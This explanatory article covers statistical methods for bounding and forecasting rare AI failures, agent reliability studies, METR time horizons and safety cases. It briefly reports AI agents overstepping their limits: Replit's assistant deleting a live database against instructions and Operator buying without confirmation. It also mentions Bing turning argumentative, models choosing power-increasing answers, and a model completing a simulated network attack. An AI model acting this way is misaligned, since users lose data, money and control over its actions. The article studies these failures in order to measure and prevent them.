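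| System | Tolerated failure rate | Clean testing needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Level 4 protective function, needed at most once a year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 demands | 30,000 to 300,000 demands |
| Level 4 function in continuous use | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion hours | 300 million to 3 billion hours |
| Flight-critical software | 1 in a billion ten-hour flights | 3 billion flights |
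| The bank's assistant | 1 in 100,000 conversations | 300,000 conversations |

Testing is feasible for the first row. Butler and Finelli allow for systems like this, which act rarely but which engineers can test quickly. An emergency shutdown system may go years without a real demand, but a test rig can simulate thousands of demands in a day.

Calling a chatbot "level 4" would be misleading, even though the bank's limit is as strict as the toughest one for a shutdown system. A shutdown system that fails once in 100,000 demands and gets one demand a year would fail about once in 100,000 years. At the same failure rate, the bank's assistant would leak about 30 times a year because it handles far more requests.

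Language models are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies of a model, whereas Butler and Finelli assumed that a tester could rarely afford more than ten copies of an expensive system. In most other respects aircraft are easier. Engineers can check an aircraft's software against a specification, but nobody wrote the rules inside a language model. The software's inputs come mostly from sensors and from pilots who are not trying to make it fail, while some users of language models are. Most harmful answers also do far less damage than a crash, so there is no reason to hold every chatbot to a failure rate of one in a billion, though a model that could help somebody make a weapon may well deserve a limit that strict.

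### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

When an evaluator can't run enough tests, the alternative is to measure something that changes gradually and extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic, do this with the elicitation probability, which is the probability that one given prompt produces the behaviour being tested for. A prompt that has never yet produced a harmful answer may still have an elicitation probability of 0.001, and another may have 0.01. In a larger set of prompts, the highest value will probably be higher still. Their method forecasts how quickly it rises:

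1. Draw m prompts at random from the population of interest, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
3. Rank the scores. About i/m of all prompts should score at least as high as the i-th highest. Call this share S(ψ).
4. Fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores. The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer.
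5. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, and convert it back into a probability.

The double logarithm in step 2 turns a probability of one in a million into −2.6, 1% into −1.5 and 50% into 0.4. Every score converts back into a probability below 1, so the line can't produce an impossible forecast.

The straight line in step 4 comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies extremes such as record floods. For many random quantities, the distribution of the largest of many values approaches one of three shapes. In one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of S falls along a straight line in the tail. Jones and colleagues give a rough argument for expecting this shape, but rely mainly on how well it fits.

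To derive the forecast, let Q(n) be the score that one prompt in n exceeds. Its share is 1/n by definition, so

log(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b

−log n − b = a × Q(n)

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The paper prints the last line with log n − b in the brackets, but its previous line matches the first line here, so the minus sign must be a misprint and should be a plus. The difference is large. Suppose the fitted line passes through a probability of 0.1% for the top prompt in 100 and 1% for the top prompt in 1,000. Then a is −5.68 and b is −15.58. The correct formula gives 1% at n = 1,000, 4.6% at 10,000 and 13% at 100,000, while the printed one gives 98% at n = 1,000. The accuracy of the published forecasts suggests that the researchers' own software had the right sign.

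The same line gives forecasts of three kinds of risk:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts. The forecast for 100,000 prompts in the example is 13%.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability is above some threshold. For a threshold of 50%, the line gives about one prompt in 47 million.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each of n prompts runs once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). The method uses the measured probabilities for ordinary prompts and the line for the rarest ones.

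Aggregate risk can be high even if no single prompt is likely to cause a failure, because small probabilities add up over many prompts. A claim that a model "will not" do something depends on aggregate risk, while a claim that no prompt fails more often than some limit depends on worst-query risk.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, a model generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. In most experiments, the behaviour was writing one fixed sentence containing a key fact, because software can calculate the probability of a given sentence in a single pass. The researchers then forecast the worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts from samples of 100, 500 or 1,000, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

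They compared the method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, so ordinary prompts largely determine its forecast. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
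| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that share and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were so small that even these errors made little absolute difference, but a developer wouldn't know in advance which forecasts were far off.

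The method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Jones and colleagues treat 50% as the rate for an unbiased method, which seems slightly too low. At least one of n random prompts will exceed Q(n) about 63% of the time, so even a forecast that got Q(n) exactly right would be too low in about 63% of cases. The method therefore leans further towards overestimating risk than the comparison with 50% suggests, which is the safer error for a developer to make.

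The paper's introduction gives a higher success rate, 86% within a factor of ten, and Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, repeats it. That figure is for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The 72% covers all combinations of sample size and forecast length, including forecasts from just 100 prompts. Accuracy improved with sample size, so the smaller samples probably explain most of the difference. An evaluator with a few hundred prompts should expect 72% or worse.

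Anthropic's summary also reports forecasts of how likely a model is to answer a multiple-choice question with a misaligned option, such as one that increases the model's own power. Across all the questions, the average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. On questions where no instructions in the test sample had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the baseline. The advantage is much smaller on these questions, which are the ones where a developer needs a forecast.

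A fixed sentence is a poor proxy for harmful help because a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's elicitation probability would exceed one half. This test is closer to what a safety claim requires, but it took at least a million answers per topic.

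### Where the forecast can fail

The line is fitted to only ten points, and a small error in its slope matters more the further the line is extrapolated. In the example above, about one prompt in 47 million has an elicitation probability over 50%. If the score rises 30% faster with log n than the fitted line does, the figure is one in 4 million, and if it rises 30% more slowly, one in 5 billion. Slope errors of this size are common with ten points. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and list uncertainty estimates as future work.

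The line through the ten points also can't account for a separate cause of failure that the sample missed. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 contains an unusual phrase that makes the model comply every time. A sample of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of including none of these. The line might then fit the ten highest scores very well, but all ten would come from the ordinary kind of failure.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), which uses the same kind of forecast, notes that the forecast may still be too low after safety training that lowers every risk score by the same factor, because such training leaves the shape of the tail unchanged. The paper proposes fine-tuning a model so that its worst case becomes easier to forecast.

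The method also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same population. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the populations differ. They suggest sampling past traffic or running a small trial release. Either would work for the bank's ordinary customers but would not cover attackers, who change their approach once they see what the model refuses. The maximum over n random prompts may be far below what one person can reach by improving the same prompt n times.

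Jones and colleagues tested deployments of up to 100,000 distinct prompts, and they write that forecasting for billions would require only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. Butler and Finelli call extrapolation from feasible amounts of testing "dangerous", and argue that experiments at moderate failure rates cannot show that a model of reliability holds at extremely low ones. Butler and Finelli seem to have the stronger case. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, twice as many as Jones and colleagues checked, and the distance on the plot matters less than whether the same causes of failure still dominate at that scale. Extrapolating by two or three orders of magnitude is useful, and a developer can check part of it by forecasting from a tenth of the prompts and comparing the forecast with results from the rest.

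### Measuring very small probabilities

A forecast can only be as good as the elicitation probabilities that go into it. If a prompt fails once in 10,000 runs, 500 runs will show no failures 95% of the time. Angell and colleagues get round this with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it produces harmful answers much more often, sample from this altered version, and give each harmful answer a weight:

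estimated probability = average of [harmful? (1 or 0) × P_original(answer) / P_altered(answer)]

Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to write each of those answers. Out of 500 samples, 250 are harmful, each with a weight of 1/5,000. The estimate is 250/5,000 divided by 500, or one in 10,000.

On harmful requests, this method generally matched the results of 10,000 ordinary runs while using a tenth as many samples. It needs access to the model's weights, so a company that only rents access to a model can't use the method. It can also miss failures if the altered model rarely writes the kind of harmful answer that the original would. Some of the reported probabilities are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is too small to check with 10,000 ordinary runs.

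A low estimate can depend heavily on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to get around refusals. For one hateful request to Phi-4, the estimated probability rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst rewording. They then split the 7,725 reworded requests at random, used 30% to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and found close agreement. This was an easier task than the one Jones and colleagues attempted, because it extrapolated by a factor of little more than two and nearly every request would have had rewordings in both parts.

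Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrow a different technique from statistical physics. They repeatedly cut an answer off and let the model write a new ending. They accept or reject each new ending so that the text drifts towards the rare behaviour, then correct for the drift. They tested this on a small model trained on children's stories, where the rare behaviour was unusually hard-to-read output. They suggest that such estimates, for a few prompts, could feed into the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

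The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, studies something different, the chance that a randomly drawn input makes a model at temperature zero produce a particular output. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* tested estimation methods on tiny models of one to four layers, for single-token outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use about 65,000 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would usually have found no examples.

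In ARC's experiments, importance sampling over inputs gave the most accurate estimates. ARC is more interested in a second approach, which fits a distribution to the model's internal activity and calculates how often that activity would cross into the region that produces the output. This approach needs no example of the failure, so it could matter for a model that misbehaves only on a signal that no tester will guess.

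That approach depends on an assumption like the one Butler and Finelli criticised. ARC's main version splits the model's internal activity into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this tends to overestimate the probability of rare events. They also object that ARC adjusted the estimates before scoring them, using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in real use. ARC did this because the methods often returned an estimate of exactly zero, which would have had an infinite penalty.

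Their own method reaches a rare event in stages. If one case in ten passes each of six successive thresholds, one in a million passes all six, and each stage is common enough to measure. This method usually beat ARC's second approach when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted for much more, ARC's approach could do better because it mostly overestimated. An estimator that tends to overestimate may therefore be better for catastrophic risks, even if it is less accurate on average. These results come from very small models.

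Methods are beginning to appear for estimating rare failures in models that outsiders can only query. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) defines a population of prompts and estimates how often they produce severe responses. It covers ten open-weight models and some commercial models accessed only through their APIs. Where the researchers also used ordinary sampling, the two sets of estimates agreed closely, but the researchers do not claim that their method is accurate at much lower probabilities.

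The bank could try the simplest version of the forecast, which uses only repeated runs. It might take 1,000 customer conversations, insert a request for somebody else's account details into each, and run each one 100 times. If 40 of them leak at least once, the bank can fit a line to the ten highest leak rates and extend it. If the line rises steeply, that would be a good reason to repair the assistant before release. If only three leak, there are too few points to fit, and the bank would need many more samples to find ten leak rates above zero. The number of samples needed grows as the assistant gets safer. To test its limit of one leak in 100,000 conversations, the bank does better to aim for the 300,000 trials without a leak.

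## Testing agents that act over many steps

Suppose the bank gives its assistant tools to block a stolen card, change a customer's address or send a payment. The assistant is now an agent, and its mistakes take effect before anyone sees them. The bank can correct a wrong answer about fees, but it may never recover a payment to a fraudster. Rabanser and colleagues cite two real cases in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

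Small differences between runs can also grow more over many steps, because each action changes what the agent sees next. If the agent searches for a customer by surname on one run and by account number on another, it may find three records the first time and one the second. From then on, the two runs are effectively different tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) noted that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step.

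### The compounding sum

An agent that rarely makes a mistake on any single step can still fail often on long tasks. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, and a task needs 70 correct steps in a row, its chance of completing the task is 0.99^70, or about 49%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 93%.

The calculation assumes that a single error ruins the task and that errors are independent. Both assumptions are often false for agents. The table shows how much this matters when the average error rate is 1% per step.

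| How the errors behave over 70 steps | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Independent, and never repaired | 49% |
| Independent, but the agent repairs four in five | 87% |
| None on half the tasks, 2% of steps on the other half | 62% |
| All in one task in 100, which the agent misunderstands from the start | 99% |

Agents often repair their own mistakes in programming, where they can run their code, read the error message and try again. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributes models' growing ability to complete longer tasks mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes.

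Linked errors can also make an agent less reliable. An agent that writes a wrong account number in its notes may rely on it for the rest of the task, and each later step makes the mistake harder to find. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became argumentative and emotional in long conversations in 2023 until Microsoft limited the length of conversations. They list how errors build up over long tasks as a question for future research.

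Recovering from errors helps an agent finish its task, but often does nothing for safety. An agent that emails a customer's statement to the wrong person can notice and apologise, but the data has still leaked. If one action in 10,000 causes a leak and errors are independent, a task of 70 actions has a 0.7% chance of causing at least one. The evaluator should count the tasks that the agent completes and, separately, the tasks in which it breaks a rule at any point. Measuring both rates directly on whole tasks is safer than calculating them from the rates for individual steps.

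### How the Princeton study measured agents

The most thorough attempt to measure agents in this way is a study by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models worked on the 165 tasks of GAIA, which require web browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps, and on the 26 airline tasks of τ-bench that remained after those with faulty answer keys were removed.

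Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. The researchers also paraphrased each task five ways, simulated tool failures, and changed the format of dates and field names. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

Outcome consistency is the (2p − 1)² measure from the first section, with p the share of successful runs. Here is the calculation for five hypothetical tasks:

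| Task | Successes in five runs | p | (2p − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| B | 4 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| C | 4 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| D | 2 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| E | 0 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Average | 3 | 0.6 | 0.55 |

A task that an agent fails every time raises its consistency score as much as one it passes every time. Some models were more consistent on GAIA's hardest tasks than on its easier ones, probably because they kept failing the hardest ones. The consistency score therefore means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

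Five runs also make agents look more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task should score 0, but it would average 0.2, because five runs can never split evenly and often split 4 to 1 or 5 to 0.

Trajectory consistency measures how similar an agent's actions are across runs. One version compares how often each type of action occurs, and another compares the order of the actions by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other. Suppose the bank's agent verifies the caller's identity, opens the account and changes the address. On the next run it opens the account, verifies the identity and changes the address. The actions are the same, so the frequency score is 1. Turning one three-action sequence into the other takes two edits, so the order score is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. The order matters here because the agent opened the account on the second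 run before verifying the caller's identity. However, the score measures only whether the runs differ, so an agent that always made this mistake in the same way would score 1.

Calibration measures whether the agent's confidence matches its success rate. The researchers group tasks by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual success in each group, and subtract the weighted average gap from 1. Suppose an agent is 90% confident on 60 tasks and succeeds on 70% of them, and is 60% confident on another 40 and succeeds on 50%. Its average gap is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.16, so its calibration score is 0.84.

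An agent can be well calibrated without giving useful warning of its failures. If it succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one, its calibration is perfect, but nobody can tell from its confidence which tasks to check. The study therefore also measures discrimination, the chance that the agent is more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure.

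### Why severe violations stay out of the average

The overall reliability score averages the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability (which combines calibration and discrimination). Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average would hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1%.

The researchers' safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. Minor violations have a severity of 0.25, medium ones 0.5 and severe ones 1. If an agent breaks a rule on 4 tasks in 100, with three minor violations and one severe one, the average severity is 0.44 and the safety score is 1 − 0.04 × 0.44, or 0.98. Even this separate score makes an agent that deletes a database once in 100 tasks look quite safe. The researchers' advice to treat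 safety as a hard constraint works better if the evaluator applies it to the number of severe violations rather than to the score.

The severity scale needs checking too. A model grades each error from 0 to 10, and its instructions rate exposing personal data as "high", between 6 and 8. The study then converts scores in that range to "medium", with a weight of 0.5. Exposing a customer's data is the main failure the claim covers, so the bank would need its own scale.

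### Reliability rose much less than accuracy

Over about two years of releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The three companies' models had similar scores, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to one developer.

The average hides a good deal of variation between the measures:

- Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Agents tended to choose the same types of action on each run but to perform them in a different order.
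- Most agents coped well with tool failures and changed data formats. Their sensitivity to paraphrases varied widely, and on GAIA several models lost a lot of accuracy when the wording changed.
- Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models, although all the agents were still overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse.
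- Recent models broke far fewer rules. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

The improvement in discrimination on τ-bench seems to have had little practical value so far. The researchers checked whether accuracy would rise if agents declined the tasks they were least sure about. Most agents did no better than if they had declined tasks at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest benefit.

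In a newsletter post about an earlier version with 14 models, Rabanser and colleagues reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75%. An agent that succeeded on 77% of attempts at every task would score about 30%, and one that succeeded on 93% would score about 75%. They have since corrected an error in how an early draft stated the calculation, so this range is only a rough guide.

### How much weight the study can bear

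Two benchmarks are a narrow sample of what agents do, and the researchers used only one scaffold for each. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. One with more retries or a final check might change the results considerably. A public review on PREreview points out that scaffolding is companies' main way of making agents more reliable, so the lack of variation is a real gap.

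Another objection in the review is that the right weights depend on how the agent is used. The study gives equal weight to consistency of outcomes, actions and costs, but a hospital cares more about rule violations than about steady computing costs. According to the review, some measures may also overlap, which would count the same property twice.

The slow rise may partly reflect how the robustness score is designed. Tool failures and changed formats make up two thirds of it, and most agents are already near the maximum on both.

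Those high scores may also reflect an easy test. The researchers inject a fault into 20% of tool calls. In their pseudocode, the test software then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success, before it returns an error. An agent would therefore see an error on only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). According to the paper's text, however, the agent makes the retries, so the experiment may have been harder than the pseudocode suggests.

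Another weakness is that the paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote, can be easier than the original questions. In one published example, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One paraphrase names both France and Paris, so the agent only has to find the population. A drop in accuracy on such paraphrases is still informative, but a score near 1 may partly reflect easier questions.

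The findings on rule-breaking depend on a small number of tasks and on GPT-4o's judgement. Each agent did 130 ordinary runs of τ-bench, five on each of 26 tasks. Even if none of those runs contained a severe violation, the 95% upper bound on the average rate over similar tasks would be about 11%, because there are only 26 tasks. The researchers argue that their measures could have revealed the weaknesses behind the Replit and Operator incidents before release. That seems optimistic for rare failures, since an action that occurs in 1% of runs has about a 95% chance of not appearing in five runs of a task.

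None of this overturns the main result, because the low outcome consistency is calculated from counts of success and failure and doesn't depend on the weights or the grader. The rate at which reliability is improving is much less certain, and the study includes no model released after May 2026.

### Whether better models will make this unnecessary

Rabanser and colleagues accept that improving accuracy would eventually make agents consistent, because an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, but they say that current agents are far from that limit. Under the formula for outcome consistency, the lowest possible score rises as accuracy approaches 100%. At an average accuracy of 60%, the score can be anywhere from 0.04, if the agent succeeds 60% of the time on each task, to 1, if it always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest. The lowest possible score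 is 0.64 at 90% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%.

High accuracy removes most of the inconsistency, but the remainder can still be too much for a safety claim. An agent that handles 3 million requests a year with 99.9% accuracy gets 3,000 of them wrong. In the newsletter post, Rabanser and colleagues estimate that reliability remains a separate concern for autonomous work in high-stakes settings until accuracy reaches between 99.9% and 99.999%. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course for this. They admit that extending their trend in a straight line would give perfect reliability within three years, but they offer the reasonable guess that each tenfold cut in failures will be as hard as the previous one.

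Others object that variety can be useful. A brainstorming tool would be poor if it produced the same ideas every time, and an agent with several routes to a goal can switch when one is blocked. The researchers reply that users can leave out the measures that don't suit their purpose. Whether variation weakens a safety claim may depend on what varies. It hardly matters if the bank's agent finds a customer's record in three different ways, as long as it verifies the caller's identity first on every run.

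A bank can test whether its agent checks a caller's identity before changing an address. It builds a copy of its database, resets it before every run, and gives the agent 200 tasks five times each. Suppose 940 of the 1,000 runs leave the database in the correct final state, which is how τ-bench scores success. The bank then has a program search the action logs for address changes made before the identity check. It finds 12, and in nine of them the caller was the real customer, so the final state was correct. Checking only final states would have missed those nine, although a fraudster could have exploited the same shortcut. The bank can also block the address tool until the log contains a completed identity check, so that ordinary code enforces this rule and the bank doesn't have to rely on the agent's consistency for it.

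### Capabilities that too few attempts will miss

An evaluator who makes only a few attempts can miss a dangerous capability if the model succeeds only some of the time. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. If the true success rate is 30%, an evaluator who made a single attempt would have had a 70% chance of missing the capability.

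| True success rate | Missed in 1 attempt | Missed in 3 | Missed in 10 | Missed in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 34% | 3% | 0.002% |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 35% | 4% |
| 3% | 97% | 91% | 74% | 40% |

Ten attempts leave the success rate very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, another ten attempts would have about an even chance of producing no successes. Comparisons between models are just as uncertain. If an older model had failed all ten of its attempts and the two models were equally capable, there would still be about a one-in-ten chance that all three successes came from the newer one.

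An agent that fails at a dangerous task ten times in a row may still succeed fairly often. The 95% upper bound on its success rate is 26%, and at that rate an attacker who can try ten times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Claims that an agent cannot complete a long attack go out of date quickly because success rates compound across steps. If each step succeeds independently, an agent with a 90% success rate per step completes a 32-step attack in 3% of attempts, while an agent with a 96.3% rate completes it in 30%. A modest improvement in reliability, perhaps from a better scaffold or a few more retries, can therefore turn an attack that almost always fails into one that often works, even if the model learns no new technique.

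Long attempts are expensive, so evaluators can rarely make hundreds of them. Recording how far each attempt got helps. Suppose none of 20 attempts finishes, but eight reach step 20. The evaluator saves the state of those eight at that step and starts five new attempts from each. If four of the 40 new attempts finish, the estimated success rate is 0.4 × 0.1, or 4%. At that rate, 20 full attempts could easily all fail. The saved state has to include the agent's notes and conversation as well as the network, since an agent that resumes without its earlier plan may behave differently.

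### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of how well agents handle long tasks is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the human times at which the curve gives those chances of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can complete, not how long it can work alone.

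On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. The curve shows why they are so far apart. If h is the 50% horizon and b is a number that sets the steepness, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

1. At the 80% horizon, 1 + (t/h)^b = 1/0.8 = 1.25, so (t/h)^b = 1/4.
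2. Solving for t gives t = h / 4^(1/b).
3. For Claude Opus 4.5, h/t is 289 minutes divided by 27, or 10.7, so b is about 0.58.

With b this low, the curve is shallow, and success falls slowly as tasks get longer. Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% therefore requires much shorter tasks.

The same figures can be used to check the compounding calculation. If the agent had a constant chance of a fatal error for every minute of human work, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32), or 93 minutes instead of the measured 27. The most likely reason for the difference is that tasks of equal length vary greatly in difficulty. METR reports that on tasks taking people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

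The gap between the horizons can also widen as models improve. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's figures for GPT-5 of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Claude Opus 4.5, released a few months later, had more than twice the 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer. This compares only two models, and METR finds that the long-term trends at 50% and 80% are very similar.

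The 50% and 80% horizons both fall far short of the reliability that a safety claim about an agent's conduct needs, since an agent at its 80% horizon still fails one task in five. Extending the fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.5 gives a 90% horizon of about 7 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. The 7-second estimate is therefore only a rough sign that the 50% horizon is a poor guide to dependable performance.

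When the claim is that a model cannot do something, an evaluator who treats a 50% horizon of five hours as the model's limit would underestimate the danger, because an attacker who can retry may be satisfied with a 20% chance of success. The curve is symmetrical, so the 20% horizon is 10.7 times the 50% horizon, or about 52 hours. This is another rough extrapolation, since few of METR's tasks are anywhere near that long.

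### The newest figures

Too few of the tasks are long enough to measure recent models reliably. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The current set, which METR (2026) introduced in January, has 228 tasks. Only 31 take people 8 hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of those. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's June estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how it scored cheating.

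In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models did worse where success required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

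Results from real work are also lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October, its agents' success rate on internal research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight. If the same kind of curve applies, October's figures imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. Success depended heavily on the type of work. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models.

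The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that estimates based on METR's chart are far too high for real work. He points out that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own internal work grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of the chart predict. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and score lower when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check does.

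The lower figures are a good reason not to rely on an agent for a day's unsupervised office work. They are less reassuring about cyberattacks, where an attacker usually finds out at once whether an attempt worked and can run the agent again.

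## Deciding on release and keeping the evidence current

An online shop wants to release a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. The agent will handle 100,000 conversations a month, and the owner can tolerate at most 10 unauthorised refunds a month, so the failure rate must be at most 1 in 10,000 conversations. The shop has run 3,000 varied test conversations without an unauthorised refund, and somebody has to decide whether that is enough evidence to release the agent.

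A test of 3,000 independent conversations without a failure is too small to support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, its 95% upper bound is 1 in 1,000, which allows up to 100 unauthorised refunds a month. Supporting the lower rate takes about 30,000 independent conversations without a failure.

The owner should also say whether "at most 10" is an average or a limit for each month. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, the average is 10 a month, but the total would exceed 10 by chance in about 42% of months. To stay within 10 in 95% of months, the average has to be about 6, which requires a rate of 1 in 16,000 and about 49,000 clean conversations to show it. The figures below treat 10 as an average.

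### The safety case

Safety-critical industries set out this kind of reasoning in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case has a claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them for developers of the most capable models. It doesn't cover companies that build products on those models, such as the shop, but they can use the same form.

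The shop claims that the agent, as configured for customers, issues an unauthorised refund in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Its evidence is the test logs, which a program has compared with the order database. The shop has to show that the test conversations resemble real ones, that the agent runs the same way in both, that the program catches every unauthorised refund, and that there are enough conversations without an unauthorised refund to support the claimed rate.

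Inconsistency can make a claim false. For example, the claim "The agent follows the refund policy" is false if the agent breaks the policy even once in 5,000 conversations.

A single successful rerun after a fix can be misleading evidence. Suppose a test conversation ends in a wrong refund, and a developer edits the agent's instructions, reruns the conversation once and marks the problem as fixed. If that conversation fails in 10% of runs, the rerun had a 90% chance of passing even without the edit. The developer would need 29 reruns without a failure to be 95% sure that the conversation's failure rate is now below 10%.

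The argument fails if it relies on a step that the agent only usually takes. The shop might reason that the agent can't refund the wrong order because it always asks for the order number first. If the agent skips that question in one conversation in 500, the reasoning no longer holds. The shop could write code that blocks any refund without an order number, so that the argument would not depend on the agent asking for it.

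### The shop's options

More tests would settle the matter most directly. The shop can take 30,000 different conversations from its chat logs, and the program can label the results cheaply. But a good agent might still fail. If its true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the allowed rate, it has a 26% chance of making at least one unauthorised refund in 30,000 conversations.

The shop could also use its 3,000 tests more efficiently by testing only refund requests. Suppose one conversation in five includes a refund request, and ordinary code keeps the refund tool switched off until the customer makes one. The limit is then 10 failures in 20,000 requests, or 1 in 2,000, which takes only 6,000 clean tests to support. If all 3,000 tests had been typical refund requests, the bound would be 20 failures a month instead of 100.

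Another option is to have staff approve every refund. If the agent proposes 12,000 a month and each takes two minutes to check, this would take 400 hours a month. Staff who catch at least 90% of the wrong refunds would lower the bound from 100 to 10. The shop can measure the catch rate by planting known wrong refunds among the real ones, and catching 29 out of 29 would support a rate of at least 90%. Each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of error, so the combined confidence could be as low as 90%. Staff who rarely see a wrong refund may start approving out of habit, so the shop should keep planting wrong refunds.

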